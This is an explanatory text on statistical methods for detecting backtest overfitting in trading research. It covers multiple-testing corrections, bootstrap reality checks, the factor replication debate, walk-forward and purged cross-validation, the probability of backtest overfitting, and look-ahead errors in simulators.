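Suppose a researcher tests five strategies and wants to hold the error rate at 5%. The table gives the results and the highest p-value that each correction allows at each rank.

| Strategy | t-statistic | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.88 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| B | 2.54 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
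| C | 2.26 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| D | 2.00 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| E | 1.04 | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without any correction, A, B, C and D pass.

*Bonferroni* divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives a limit of 1% for each of the five. Only A passes. The 1% limit keeps the family-wise rate at or below 5%, because five chances of a false positive, each at most 1%, add up to at most 5%.

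*Holm* controls the same rate but misses fewer real discoveries. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/5, the next with 5%/4, and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its limit. If A is a real discovery, only the other four strategies could be false ones, so B can have a looser limit. A and B pass, and the procedure stops at C.

*Benjamini–Hochberg* controls the false discovery rate. Starting from the largest p-value, it finds the first one that is no higher than its rank times 1%. That is C's, at 0.024 against a limit of 0.03, so C and the two strategies with smaller p-values pass. The reasoning is that a cutoff of 0.024 would let through at most 5 × 0.024 = 0.12 false discoveries on average, which is 4% of the three that passed.

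The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires tests that are independent or positively related. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli holds for any kind of dependence and divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M, where M is the number of tests. For five tests the divisor is 2.28, and only A would pass. For 316 tests it is about 6.3.

### Bootstrap tests for correlated strategies

Bonferroni and Holm are valid however the strategies are correlated, but they are too strict when many of the strategies resemble one another. To keep the family-wise error rate at 5%, a tester who looks only for gains needs a bar of about 3.28 for 100 independent strategies, but only the ordinary single-test bar of 1.64 for 100 copies of one strategy. Most searches fall somewhere between, and a bootstrap can estimate the right bar from the strategies' returns.

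On five years of data, a t-statistic of 3.28 corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 1.47. The winner in the worked case of 100 trials had a ratio of 1.5, so it would just pass a family-wise test, even though its deflated Sharpe ratio was at most 0.79. The deflated ratio is the stricter test because it also accounts for sampling error in the winner's own score.

*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) presents a test of the null hypothesis that even the best strategy in a search is no better than a benchmark, such as holding the market.

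1. For each of *n* days, record how much each strategy earned beyond the benchmark, and average these differences to get d̄ₖ for strategy *k*.
2. Build an artificial history of the same length by drawing blocks of consecutive days at random, with replacement. All strategies get the same days, which preserves the correlation between them, and the blocks preserve streaks within each one.
3. In the artificial history, subtract each strategy's original average from its new average, d̄*ₖ, and keep the largest result.
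4. Repeat this 500 or 1,000 times.

The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the second of these quantities exceeds the first:

$$T = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,\bar d_k, \qquad T^* = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,(\bar d^{*}_k-\bar d_k)$$

Subtracting the original averages makes every strategy exactly as good as the benchmark, so the artificial winners come out ahead only by luck. Adding a near-copy of an existing strategy hardly changes the maximum, so researchers don't have to estimate an effective number of trials.

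White tried the Reality Check on daily forecasts of the S&P 500, a broad index of US shares. He compared 3,654 models, one for every way of choosing three indicators out of 29, with a constant forecast over 758 days. If one ignored the search, the best model had a p-value of 0.107, which some researchers would call borderline, but the Reality Check raised it to 0.367.

The method also lets one team continue another's search. The second team needs the best result so far, the best result in each artificial history, the benchmark and data, and the settings used to generate the random draws, but it doesn't need to see the strategies that the first team tried. This solves the problem of secret trials only if the first team shares those numbers and reports them honestly.

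The subtraction weakens the Reality Check because it makes a strategy that steadily lost money look as good as the benchmark in the artificial histories. If that strategy's returns are volatile, it will often come out best there by luck. Adding a thousand terrible strategies to a search can therefore keep the test from detecting a good one. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (Yin, Miki and colleagues, 2026) names the two main refinements, which Hansen and then Romano and Wolf published in 2005.

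Hansen's test of superior predictive ability keeps White's null hypothesis and resamples the same daily differences. It divides each strategy's average by its standard error, so volatile strategies no longer dominate the maximum. It also leaves a strategy's bad record in place if its average is more than √(2 ln ln *n*) standard errors below the benchmark (about 1.9 for White's 758 days). Such a strategy rarely has the highest score in an artificial history, which lowers the bar for the others. Santoni and colleagues use Hansen's test as one of the five checks a strategy must pass on their platform.

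Both tests judge only whether the best strategy beats the benchmark. Romano and Wolf's stepwise method looks for every strategy that does, while controlling the family-wise error rate. It tests a separate null hypothesis for each strategy. It resamples in the same way, sets a bar from the distribution of the maximum, and accepts every strategy above that bar. It then removes the accepted strategies, computes a lower bar from the rest, and repeats until nothing more passes. This extends Holm's method by taking correlation into account. The gain is small if few strategies pass. With 100 independent strategies, accepting ten lowers the bar only from 3.28 to 3.25, and accepting fifty lowers it to 3.08.

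### The case for a t-statistic of 3

The bootstrap needs the returns of every strategy tried. For published research, often only a t-statistic is available, and nobody knows how many tests went unpublished. Harvey, Liu and Zhu addressed this problem for factors, which are variables, such as a company's size or recent returns, that researchers propose to explain why some shares earn more than others. They collected 316 factors from 313 papers.

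The first calculation assumes that those factors were the only ones anyone had tried. Under that assumption, the Bonferroni correction requires a t-statistic of 3.78, and Holm requires 3.64. Benjamini–Yekutieli requires 3.39 for a false discovery rate of 1% and 2.78 for 5%.

To estimate the missing tests, Harvey and colleagues assumed that the sizes of all t-statistics, published or not, follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are always more common than large ones. They also assumed that their sample included every factor above 2.57. In an exponential distribution, the average distance above any cutoff equals the mean of the whole distribution. That distance was 2.07 in their sample, so the share of tests below the cutoff should be

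$$1-e^{-2.57/2.07} \approx 71\%$$

The sample had 238 factors above 2.57. If those were the 29% that got published, researchers had tried about 820 in total, and the four bars rise to 4.01, 3.96, 3.68 and 3.18. This calculation infers the distribution of the unpublished results entirely from the published ones.

Their second model allows for correlation between factors and assumes that some have no true return while the rest have returns of varying size. With a correlation of 0.2, which they consider realistic, the model estimates that 1,378 factors were tried and that 44% of them had no true return. The t-statistic a factor must exceed is then 3.91 for a family-wise error rate of 5%, 2.95 for a false discovery rate of 1%, and 2.27 for a false discovery rate of 5%. The paper's well-known advice that a new factor needs a t-statistic above 3.0 therefore corresponds, in this model, to a false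 discovery rate of about 1%, which is a very low tolerance for error.

These figures depend heavily on a guess that half of the factors with t-statistics between 1.96 and 2.57 were never published. If two thirds were missing, the estimated number of tests would nearly double to 2,696, the share with no true return would rise to 72%, and the bar for a 5% false discovery rate would be a t-statistic of 2.76.

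A t-statistic of 3 corresponds to an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.67 over twenty years, or 0.95 over ten. Harvey and colleagues would accept a lower t-statistic for a factor derived from economic theory, because theory leaves less room for searching, but they still consider 2.0 too low. They also defend a higher threshold for new factors than for old ones, because the easy discoveries have been made, stock-market data are limited, and computers have made searching easy.

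Harvey, Sancetta and Zhao (2026), in *What Threshold Should be Applied to Tests of Factor Models?*, get a lower bound on the proper cutoff without assuming anything about the total number of tests, and again recommend at least 3.0. They also recommend the *local* false discovery rate, which is the probability that a factor with a particular t-statistic is false.

The local rate matters because an average over all discoveries understates how often the weakest ones are false. Chen (2022), in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, simulated the second model of Harvey, Liu and Zhu. About 305 factors had t-statistics above 2.27, and 13 of them (4%) were false. Of the 305, 210 had t-statistics above 2.95, and two of those were false. The 95 factors between 2.27 and 2.95 therefore included 11 false ones, or 12%.

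### Reducing a reported Sharpe ratio

Harvey and Liu's *Backtesting* uses the same corrections to shrink a reported Sharpe ratio instead of passing or failing it. They convert the ratio to a t-statistic and then to a p-value, correct the p-value for the number of tests, and convert the result back to a Sharpe ratio.

In the worked example of 100 trials over five years, the best strategy's Sharpe ratio of 1.5 gives a t-statistic of 3.35 and a p-value of 0.0008. The test counts large losses as well as large gains, so this p-value is twice that of a test for gains alone. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of trials, which gives 0.08. That corresponds to a t-statistic of 1.75, which reduces the Sharpe ratio from 1.5 to 0.78.

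The size of the cut depends on the original ratio. On the same data, a ratio of 1.2 would fall to 0.15, while a ratio of 2.0 would fall only to 1.50. The customary 50% discount is therefore about right for a ratio of 1.5, much too small for 1.2 and too large for 2.0.

The reduced ratio of 0.78 means only that a ratio of 1.5 from the best of 100 tests is about as surprising as 0.78 would be from a single test. It does not estimate what the strategy will earn. The James–Stein estimate of the same winner's true ratio was 0.31, assuming the strategies averaged zero.

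### Are most published predictors false?

Harvey, Liu and Zhu concluded that most claimed findings in financial economics are likely false. Of the 296 published factors they counted as significant by the usual standard, 158 (53%) fail under Bonferroni, 142 under Holm, 132 under Benjamini–Yekutieli at 1%, and 80 (27%) under Benjamini–Yekutieli at 5%. Bonferroni, the strictest correction, is the only one under which most of the factors fail.

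Chen objects, correctly, that a factor can fail a strict test without being false. In a simulation of Harvey and colleagues' model, some factors with true average returns of 0.75% a month, or even 1.5%, fall below the Bonferroni bar, while only about 9% of the factors with t-statistics above 2 have no true return. A failed Bonferroni test shows that the evidence is too weak to rule out luck at that standard, so the number of failures doesn't estimate how many factors are worthless. Harvey and colleagues note that the number of true factors in their model is surprisingly large, though about 70% of those have Sharpe ratios below 0.5.

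The objection does not undermine the higher bar as a rule for new work. Even if most findings in a field are true, it can still make sense to require strong evidence for the next one, particularly if later ideas are worse than earlier ones.

Chen also bounds the share of false findings directly. Worthless predictors have t-statistics beyond 2 about 5% of the time, so by Bayes' rule

$$FDR \le \frac{5\%}{P(|t|>2)}$$

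The share of strategies that pass a statistical test must be calculated over all the strategies tried, including unpublished ones. As a worst case, Chen uses 29,000 strategies that a computer built from accounting ratios without any theory. Of these, 33% had t-statistics beyond 2. If researchers guided by theory do at least as well, at most 15% of their findings are false.

Limiting how many of the strategies could be worthless lowers the bound to 9%. About 38% of worthless strategies should have t-statistics between −0.5 and 0.5, but only 21.5% of the 29,000 did, so at most 56% of them can be worthless. Both bounds held in simulations that kept the real correlations between strategies. The assumption about researchers is harder to check, though it seems reasonable for predictors built from the same kind of accounting data. Harvey and colleagues included factors that nobody can trade, such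 as growth in consumption, and Chen leaves these out, so the two papers study partly different sets of factors.

In *Do t-Statistic Hurdles Need to be Raised?* (2022), Chen resampled published predictors and found, with 95% confidence, that at most 22% were false and that their t-statistics were at most 28% too high. If most of the ideas people test are good, the old t-statistic cutoff of 2 already keeps false discoveries rare, however many ideas they test.

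### Why replications disagree

Hou, Xue and Zhang reached a much gloomier result in *Replicating Anomalies* (2020). They rebuilt 452 published predictors and found that 65% had t-statistics below 1.96 and 82% fell short of 2.78. So many fell short mainly because Hou, Xue and Zhang gave tiny companies little influence. Many original studies weighted every share equally, so thousands of tiny companies could drive the result. *Replicating Anomalies* instead weighted shares by market value and used only companies on the New York Stock Exchange to set the boundaries between groups.

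Changing only the weighting in Chen's data, from equal weights to weights by market value, cut the share of the 29,000 strategies with t-statistics beyond 2 from 32.5% to 10.7% and raised the bound on false discoveries from 9% to 41%. Adjusting the value-weighted returns for market movements lowered the bound to 22%.

Another reason is that teams differ in what they count as a replication. Chen and Zimmermann, who published open code for some 200 predictors, found t-statistics as large as the original ones when they followed the original methods closely. Chen reports an average t-statistic of 4.6 in one collection of original papers, 3.6 when McLean and Pontiff rebuilt predictors over the original periods, and 3.1 when Jacobs and Müller used longer periods. Chen's formula for published t-statistics gives bounds of 11%, 18% and 32% for these averages. McLean and Pontiff's average also leaves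 out 12 of their 97 predictors because they could not reproduce the original results, and Harvey and colleagues argue that such omissions make the literature look more reliable than it is.

These results are compatible. Chen and Zimmermann found that most of the original papers had reported their own calculations correctly, while Hou, Xue and Zhang found that the patterns often do not hold among companies large enough to matter to a big investor.

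Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, changed the statistics as well. They limited the weight of the largest companies without giving tiny ones an equal say, and they estimated all the factors together in a Bayesian model. The model starts from the assumption that each factor's alpha, its return beyond what market exposure explains, is probably near zero. If that prior has standard deviation τ, and the estimated alpha has standard error *s*, the evidence for a single factor shrinks to

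$$t_{\text{shrunk}} = t\,\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}}$$

When τ equals *s*, a t-statistic of 1.8 shrinks to 1.27. The prior alone therefore reduces the number of factors that pass, as a correction for multiple testing would.

Joint estimation can reverse this. Suppose four factors measure the same underlying effect, each has a t-statistic of 1.8, and their errors are independent. Pooling them halves the standard error and doubles the t-statistic to 3.6, which shrinkage reduces only to 3.22. All four factors now pass, where none did before. Real factors share much of their noise and differ in their true returns, so the gain is smaller in practice. Jensen and colleagues found that more than four fifths of factors replicated. Bonferroni raises the threshold for every factor each time another is tested, but in their model a related factor that also worked counts as evidence for the others.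 The better treatment depends on whether the new factor is further evidence of the same effect or just another attempt on the same data.

| Study | How it weighted shares | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey, Liu and Zhu | As in each original paper | Published factors that fail a corrected test | 27% to 53% |
| Hou, Xue and Zhang | By market value | Rebuilt predictors with t below 1.96 | 65% |
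| Chen | Equally | Upper bound on false discoveries | 9% |
| Chen | By market value | Upper bound on false discoveries | 41% |
| Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen | By market value, with a cap | Factors that fail in a joint Bayesian model | Under 20% |

How a backtest treats small companies probably matters more to an investor than the choice between Bonferroni and Bayes. Chen counts a predictor as "true" if its average return before trading costs is not zero, and notes that published strategies have not been profitable in recent years after subtracting the gap between buying and selling prices. A backtest has a systematic error if its profit comes from shares in tiny companies at prices nobody could have traded at.

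## Splitting the data by time: walk-forward tests and the probability of overfitting

The corrections described so far adjust a score for the search that produced it. A researcher can also keep some data out of the search and test the chosen strategy on that data. This is harder with market data than with, say, data on hospital patients, because neighbouring days share information and there is only one history to divide.

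### Holding back the last years

The simplest design is a single holdout. A researcher with data from 2015 to 2024 chooses a strategy on the first eight years and tests it once on the last two. With two years of data, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.7. A worthless strategy therefore has about an 8% chance of scoring above 1, and a strategy with a true ratio of 1 has the same chance of scoring below zero.

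*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) gives several reasons to distrust this design. Researchers already know roughly what happened in the holdout years. Someone designing a strategy now knows that technology shares did well in 2023 and 2024, and may unintentionally favour them. Short records are also a problem. The paper cites a rule against using a holdout with fewer than 1,000 observations, which is about 20 years of data for a strategy that trades weekly. Holding back the latest years means designing the strategy without the data that most resembles the future, and holding back the earliest years means testing it on the least representative data.

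They also object that a holdout ignores how many strategies the researcher tried. This is a problem only if the researcher returns to the holdout after a disappointing result. If the researcher tests 10,000 strategies on the first eight years and only the winner on the last two, the winner's score on those two years isn't inflated by the selection.

### Walk-forward testing

Walk-forward validation repeats the holdout test over successive periods. The researcher fits the strategy on past data, tests it on the next period, then moves forward and fits it again. The training window can expand, keeping all earlier data, or roll, dropping the oldest year each time. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) traces the method to Pardo's 1992 work and describes it as still the industry standard for realistic trading simulation.

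| Test year | Expanding window trains on | Rolling window trains on |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2015–2018 | 2015–2018 |
| 2020 | 2015–2019 | 2016–2019 |
| 2021 | 2015–2020 | 2017–2020 |
| 2022 | 2015–2021 | 2018–2021 |
| 2023 | 2015–2022 | 2019–2022 |
| 2024 | 2015–2023 | 2020–2023 |

Joining the six test years gives one out-of-sample record, from which the researcher computes a Sharpe ratio.

Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proves a limit on every design that trains only on the past. If α is the smallest training set as a share of all the data, and β is the share of the data that the design tests, then

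$$\alpha + \beta \le 1$$

An early test has little data before it to train on. In the table, the smallest training set is 40% of the data and the tests cover the remaining 60%, so testing more years would mean starting with a shorter training window.

The expanding windows average 6.5 years of training data and the rolling windows each have four, but the strategy that goes live can train on all ten. Walk-forward results therefore tend to be somewhat pessimistic. Li points out that they also favour simple models, because complex ones usually gain more from extra data. A rolling window makes both biases worse, but it may still be the better choice if old data no longer resemble the current market. Li recommends reporting the result and training set size for each test period, rather than a single average.

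The number of test periods can overstate the evidence when the periods overlap. In *The GT-Score*, Sheppert (2026) trains on four years, tests on the next two, and then moves both periods forward a year at a time, which gives nine tests between 2014 and 2024. Consecutive tests share a year, so the nine results are far from independent.

A good average can also depend on one unusual period. Graziano ran a rolling walk-forward test on the PepsiCo and Coca-Cola strategy, training on the two years before each test year. The Sharpe ratio was 2.14 in 2020, −0.07 in 2021 and −0.50 in 2022. The combined ratio was 0.64, but 12 of the 14 trades and all of the profit came from 2020, when the pandemic disrupted markets. The best entry threshold also changed from one training window to the next. Even without these problems, a ratio of 0.64 over three years is only about 1.1 standard errors above zero.

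*AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* (2026) adds two rules. A strategy must pass in a majority of test windows, and it is rejected if it has a catastrophic result in any one window. Graziano's strategy, which made money in one window of three, would presumably fail.

### How a 20-day label leaks across a split

Many strategies use a machine-learning model trained on dated examples. Each example pairs features known on that date, such as recent average returns, with a label the model learns to predict. Suppose the label is the return over the next 20 trading days, and the test period is October 2024.

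The training example for Tuesday, September 17 has a label that runs through October 15. The first test example, for October 1, has a label that runs through October 29. The two labels share the ten trading days from October 2 to October 15. If daily returns are independent, labels that start *d* days apart have a correlation of

$$\frac{20-d}{20} \quad \text{for } d < 20$$

and zero beyond that. Here *d* is 10, so the correlation is 0.5. The features on the two dates are also similar, because a moving average changes slowly. A model that memorizes the September example can therefore seem to predict October's returns when it has really seen part of the answer.

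Purging deletes the training examples whose labels overlap those of the test period. Here it removes the 19 trading days from September 4 to September 30. A walk-forward test also needs this gap, even though all its training examples come before the test, because no trader on October 1 could have known the return through October 15.

Cross-validation also trains on data from after the test period. In *k*-fold cross-validation, a researcher cuts the data into *k* blocks, trains on all but one, tests on that one, and repeats until every block has been the test block. Each training set contains (*k* − 1)/*k* of the data. Because the last test label, for October 31, runs through November 29, purging must also remove the training examples from November 1 to November 27.

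An embargo extends the gap after the test period. A training example from early December shares no label days with October's examples, but its features may include a 20-day average of November's returns, and those returns are part of October's labels. Volatility also persists from week to week. Li suggests a total gap equal to the label's length plus two or three times the period over which the data stay noticeably correlated.

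With ten years of daily data in ten blocks, purging 20 days on each side of the test block and adding a 10-day embargo removes about 50 of the 2,520 days from each training set. With shorter blocks, the gaps stay the same length, so more training data is lost per day tested.

Leakage can also occur when an open position or a trailing stop-loss carries over from the training window into the test. *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* resets the strategy's state between the two to prevent this.

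Purging cannot undo the effect of training a model on data from after the test period. A model trained on 2020 and tested on 2019 has already been fitted to the pandemic market, and leaving a gap of a few weeks between the training and test data doesn't change that. Li concludes that cross-validation can show whether a type of model suits a period, but only a walk-forward test shows whether someone could have earned the profit at the time.

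### Many paths through one history

Walk-forward validation gives one record. Combinatorial purged cross-validation, which López de Prado introduced in 2018, gives several by testing more than one block at a time. A researcher cuts the data into *N* blocks, uses every possible set of *k* blocks as the test data, and trains a new model on the rest each time, with purging and an embargo at every boundary. The numbers of splits and complete test records, or paths, are

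$$\text{splits} = \binom{N}{k}, \qquad \text{paths} = \binom{N-1}{k-1}$$

Suppose a researcher divides ten years of data into five two-year blocks and tests on two at a time, training on the other three. There are ten ways to choose the two test blocks. Each block serves as test data four times, once with each of the other blocks, so the researcher can assemble four full ten-year records in which no model trades on a block it trained on. These records give four Sharpe ratios instead of one.

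More paths mean less training data for each model. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) divides its data into ten blocks and tests on eight at a time, which gives 45 splits and 36 paths. The purge and the embargo are 21 days each. Each model trains on only two blocks, or about 3.5 years of data.

The 36 paths all cover the same market history and differ only in which blocks trained the models. Their spread shows how much the results depend on the training data, but not how the strategy would do in a different decade. Averaging 36 paths therefore provides much less evidence than averaging 36 independent histories.

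### Testing the designs on pure noise

Li compared five designs on 3,000 independent random returns, so the true correlation between prediction and outcome was zero. The labels each covered 20 periods, and the features were four moving averages of past returns. The model copied the label of the training example with the most similar features. The table gives the average over eight runs.

| Design | Share of data tested | Reported correlation | Standard error |
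|---|---|---|---|
| Five-fold, examples shuffled | 100% | 0.318 | 0.012 |
| Five-fold, whole blocks | 100% | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Five-fold, purged | 100% | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| Expanding walk-forward | 50% | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Holdout | 20% | 0.044 | 0.028 |

Shuffling caused nearly all of the false correlation. It scatters test examples among training examples, so almost every test label has a near-copy in the training set. When the data is split into whole blocks, the model trains on just as much future data, but only the test examples near the block edges have such close neighbours in the training set. In a separate test, Li removed the training examples nearest each test example. The false correlation fell from 0.34 with no gap to 0.07 with a gap of four periods, 0.01 with ten, and about zero with 16 or more.

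Purging made no measurable difference once the blocks were kept whole. It would matter more with many short blocks, which have more edges. Copying the nearest example is an unusually easy way to exploit a leak, so 0.318 is probably close to a worst case.

Li's random market never changes, which removes the main reason to prefer a walk-forward test. *Backtest Overfitting in the Machine Learning Era* (Arian, Norouzi Mobarekeh and Seco, 2024) also compares the standard designs on synthetic data. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* summarizes the result as a clear advantage for combinatorial purged cross-validation in limiting overfitting. That supports using the method to choose between models, but its results aren't forecasts of live returns, because most of its models still train on data from after the test period.

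### Rerunning a walk-forward test until it passes

A walk-forward test keeps each model from training on future data, but the researcher can still look at the result, change the strategy and run the test again. After enough attempts, the six test years in the earlier example are in-sample, because the researcher has used them to choose the strategy.

A Sharpe ratio estimated from six years of data has a standard error of about 0.41. If the researcher requires a ratio of 0.5, a worthless strategy passes about 11% of the time, so it takes nine independent attempts on average to find one that passes. The best of 100 worthless strategies should reach about 1.03, according to the K(N) formula used to set the luck threshold for ordinary backtests. The researcher can truthfully call the winning record out-of-sample in the sense that no model trained on its own test period, but all of the apparent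 profit comes from selecting the luckiest result.

Combinatorial designs have the same weakness. Santoni and colleagues run a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best parameter settings found so far, and score each candidate by combinatorial purged cross-validation. With the default 50 candidates and 20 generations, the algorithm makes up to about a thousand evaluations. Scoring candidates this way steers the search away from settings that work only on their training data, but Santoni and colleagues acknowledge that the winning setting still has the highest of many noisy scores.

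*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) proves that when returns are unpredictable, the winning strategy's walk-forward t-statistic does not grow with the number of strategies tried, although its in-sample t-statistic does. The proof assumes that every choice, including how to prepare the data, was made using only in-sample data. Nikolopoulos suggests checking this by running the whole research process on artificial markets with no predictable returns. Significant walk-forward results in those markets indicate a flaw in the process, though a few false alarms are to be expected, because over a single year the t-statistic exceeds its usual limits more often than theory predicts.

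Li recommends combining the designs by choosing the settings with purged cross-validation on earlier data, then testing them on a later period that played no part in the choice. The later period is still a single stretch of history, so if it contains no crash, the test cannot show how the strategy behaves in one.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

The designs above test strategies, while Bailey and colleagues test the practice of choosing the strategy with the best backtest. They define the probability of backtest overfitting as the chance that the strategy with the best in-sample performance ranks below the median out-of-sample. If this probability is one half, choosing the best backtest is no better on this measure than choosing at random.

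They estimate the probability by combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, which needs only the recorded returns of every trial:

1. Put the returns in a table with one row per period and one column for each of the *N* strategies.
2. Cut the rows into an even number *S* of equal blocks, keeping the order within each block.
3. List every way to take half the blocks as in-sample data, leaving the other half out-of-sample.
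4. In each split *c*, find the strategy with the best in-sample score, and let *r* be its out-of-sample rank, from 1 for the worst to *N* for the best.
5. Convert the rank to a relative rank ω and take its logit λ.
6. Count the share of splits in which λ is zero or less.

In symbols,

$$\omega_c = \frac{r_c}{N+1}, \qquad \lambda_c = \ln\frac{\omega_c}{1-\omega_c}, \qquad PBO = \frac{\text{number of splits with } \lambda_c \le 0}{\binom{S}{S/2}}$$

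The logit is positive when the winner beats the median and zero when the winner is the median. Using the logit makes the distribution easier to plot, but counting the splits with ω at or below one half would give the same probability of overfitting.

This example has three strategies and four blocks, and it scores strategies by total return. The first table gives each strategy's return in each block, in percent.

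| Strategy | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Z | −3 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Four blocks give six splits.

| In-sample | Out-of-sample | Winner and its in-sample return | Its out-of-sample return | Rank | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | C, D | X, 6 | −2 | 1 | −1.10 |
| A, C | B, D | Y, 5 | 5 | 3 | 1.10 |
| A, D | B, C | X, 5 | −1 | 1 | −1.10 |
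| B, C | A, D | Y, 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| B, D | A, C | Y, 5 | 5 | 3 | 1.10 |
| C, D | A, B | Z, 7 | −3 | 1 | −1.10 |

Four of the six logits are zero or negative, so the estimate is 4/6, or 0.67. Pure chance would give the same result with three strategies, because the winner gets a positive logit only if it ranks first again. With many strategies, pure chance would give a result close to 0.5.

Strategy Y made money in every block and has by far the best full record, yet the estimate is poor because a researcher with only half the data would often have chosen X or Z. The estimate describes that choice rather than Y in particular.

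A real test needs more splits and more strategies. Bailey and colleagues suggest 16 blocks, which give 12,870 splits. With four years of data, each block covers about three months. They also suggest well over ten strategies, because with three, a strategy can have only three possible ranks. They treat 0.05 as the customary threshold and reject a backtest if its probability of overfitting is higher.

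### How accurate the estimate is

Bailey and colleagues tested the method on simulated sets of strategies. In each set, they gave every strategy but one a Sharpe ratio of exactly zero over the full period, and they varied the ratio of the remaining one.

| Sharpe ratio of the remaining strategy | 100 strategies, 1,000 days | 200 strategies, 1,000 days | 100 strategies, 2,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
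| 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |
| 1 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.4–0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2–0.3 | 0–0.04 |

The estimate moves in the right direction as data, strategies and skill change. But the top row is a misleading guide to real searches, because the simulation forces each worthless strategy to finish at exactly zero. A good first half then guarantees a bad second half, so the in-sample winner nearly always does badly out of sample. Real worthless strategies finish above or below zero by luck, and their two halves are roughly independent. The probability of overfitting should therefore average about 0.5 for them, though it can be noticeably higher or lower for any one set of strategies.

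In a more realistic example that supports this, Bailey and colleagues searched 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule on about four years of random prices. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and the estimated probability of overfitting was 55%. They then added a real effect by raising returns in the first days of each month. The new best version's Sharpe ratio was 1.54, only slightly higher and hardly enough to distinguish the two cases, but the estimated probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

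In a wider set of simulations, the estimates differed from a theoretical calculation by 2.1 percentage points on average and 9.9 at most, nearly always on the cautious side. The calculation assumes the same forced full-period ratios, so the agreement shows that the method works under that assumption but is weaker evidence of how it performs on real returns.

The large number of splits can also give a false sense of precision. Bailey and colleagues calculate an error of less than one percentage point for 16 blocks, but their calculation treats the 12,870 logits as independent. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) objects that the out-of-sample sets are highly correlated. Each set contains eight of the 16 blocks, and any two sets share four blocks on average. Dividing the same history into more blocks increases the number of splits without adding any market data.

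The estimate also depends on which trials are included as columns. Leaving out failed trials understates overfitting, and so does adding hopeless ones, because they lower the median that the winner is compared with. For a search that learns from its earlier attempts, Bailey and colleagues would include only the final result of each search. Gencay, who uses 16 blocks to assess strategies that a language model proposed, includes every logged backtest. If the model's early attempts are poor, including them will make the estimated probability of overfitting too low.

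### Overfitting that the ranks do not reveal

Combinatorially symmetric cross-validation divides up existing returns without retraining the strategies, so it measures overfitting in the choice between strategies but not in the fitting of each one. A neural network that has memorized all ten years of data will do well in every block and so rank high in every split. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022) handles this by training a trading agent separately in each split and estimating the probability of overfitting from the validation returns.

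The probability of overfitting also doesn't measure profit, because it depends only on rank. Suppose X loses 1% in every block, Y loses 2% and Z loses 3%. X ranks first both in-sample and out-of-sample in all six splits, so the probability is zero even though X loses money. Conversely, if a hundred strategies are nearly identical and all worth trading, the in-sample winner's out-of-sample rank will be close to random, so the probability will be around one half.

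Bailey and colleagues therefore also report the probability of loss, the share of splits in which the in-sample winner loses money out-of-sample. In the three-strategy case it is three out of six. In the random-price example it was 53%, and it fell to 13% after they added the real effect. The probability of loss and the probability of overfitting are both calculated as if the recorded returns were correct. If a backtest omits a trading cost that is the same for every strategy, including it would not change the strategies' ranks or the probability of overfitting, but it could raise the probability of loss from zero to one.

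## Finding errors in the simulator that statistical tests miss

Tests for luck use the returns recorded in a backtest, so they can't correct for a simulator that got those returns wrong, and more data only makes the wrong returns look more convincing. The usual faults are look-ahead (using information nobody had at the time of the trade), survivorship bias (leaving out companies that later left the market), and trades at prices or costs that were not available in the market. Even when the simulation is correct, a researcher can mistake gains from a rising market for the strategy's skill.

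### A strategy that knew the next day's returns

Gencay tested whether statistics alone can catch look-ahead, using daily prices for 453 large US companies. Only the 200 most heavily traded were eligible at any time. Gencay gave one strategy, the oracle, the next day's return as an input and ran it alongside honest strategies and passive portfolios. The design period was 2017 to 2021, and the holdout was 2022 to 2025.

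| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, design | Sharpe ratio, holdout | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 34.7 | 51.5 | 1.00 |
| All shares, equal weights | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| S&P 500 fund | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Random weights | 0.06 | −0.09 | 0.46 |
| Momentum, without look-ahead | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

Over five years, a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 corresponds to a t-statistic of about 78, and no feasible number of trials would raise the luck threshold that high. The probability of backtest overfitting does not reveal the error either, because a strategy that uses the next day's return ranks first in every block of data. Bootstrap tests resample the same contaminated days. The holdout does not expose the error because the simulator supplied the next day's return in 2022 as well as in 2017.

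Gencay deliberately chose an extreme case, and advises treating any two-digit Sharpe ratio as a sign of leaked information. A smaller leak is more dangerous in practice. If it raised a ratio from 0.3 to 1.2, the strategy would look good and, with enough data, would pass the same tests.

### Restricting what a strategy can express

Telling a language model to avoid look-ahead is weak protection if the software still gives it access to future prices. In Gencay's system, the model never writes code. It assembles strategies from fixed tools that accept only inputs listed in a registry. The registry marks the oracle's input as unsafe, and that one mark hides the input from the catalog the model sees, makes the tools reject it, and prevents the server from running it.

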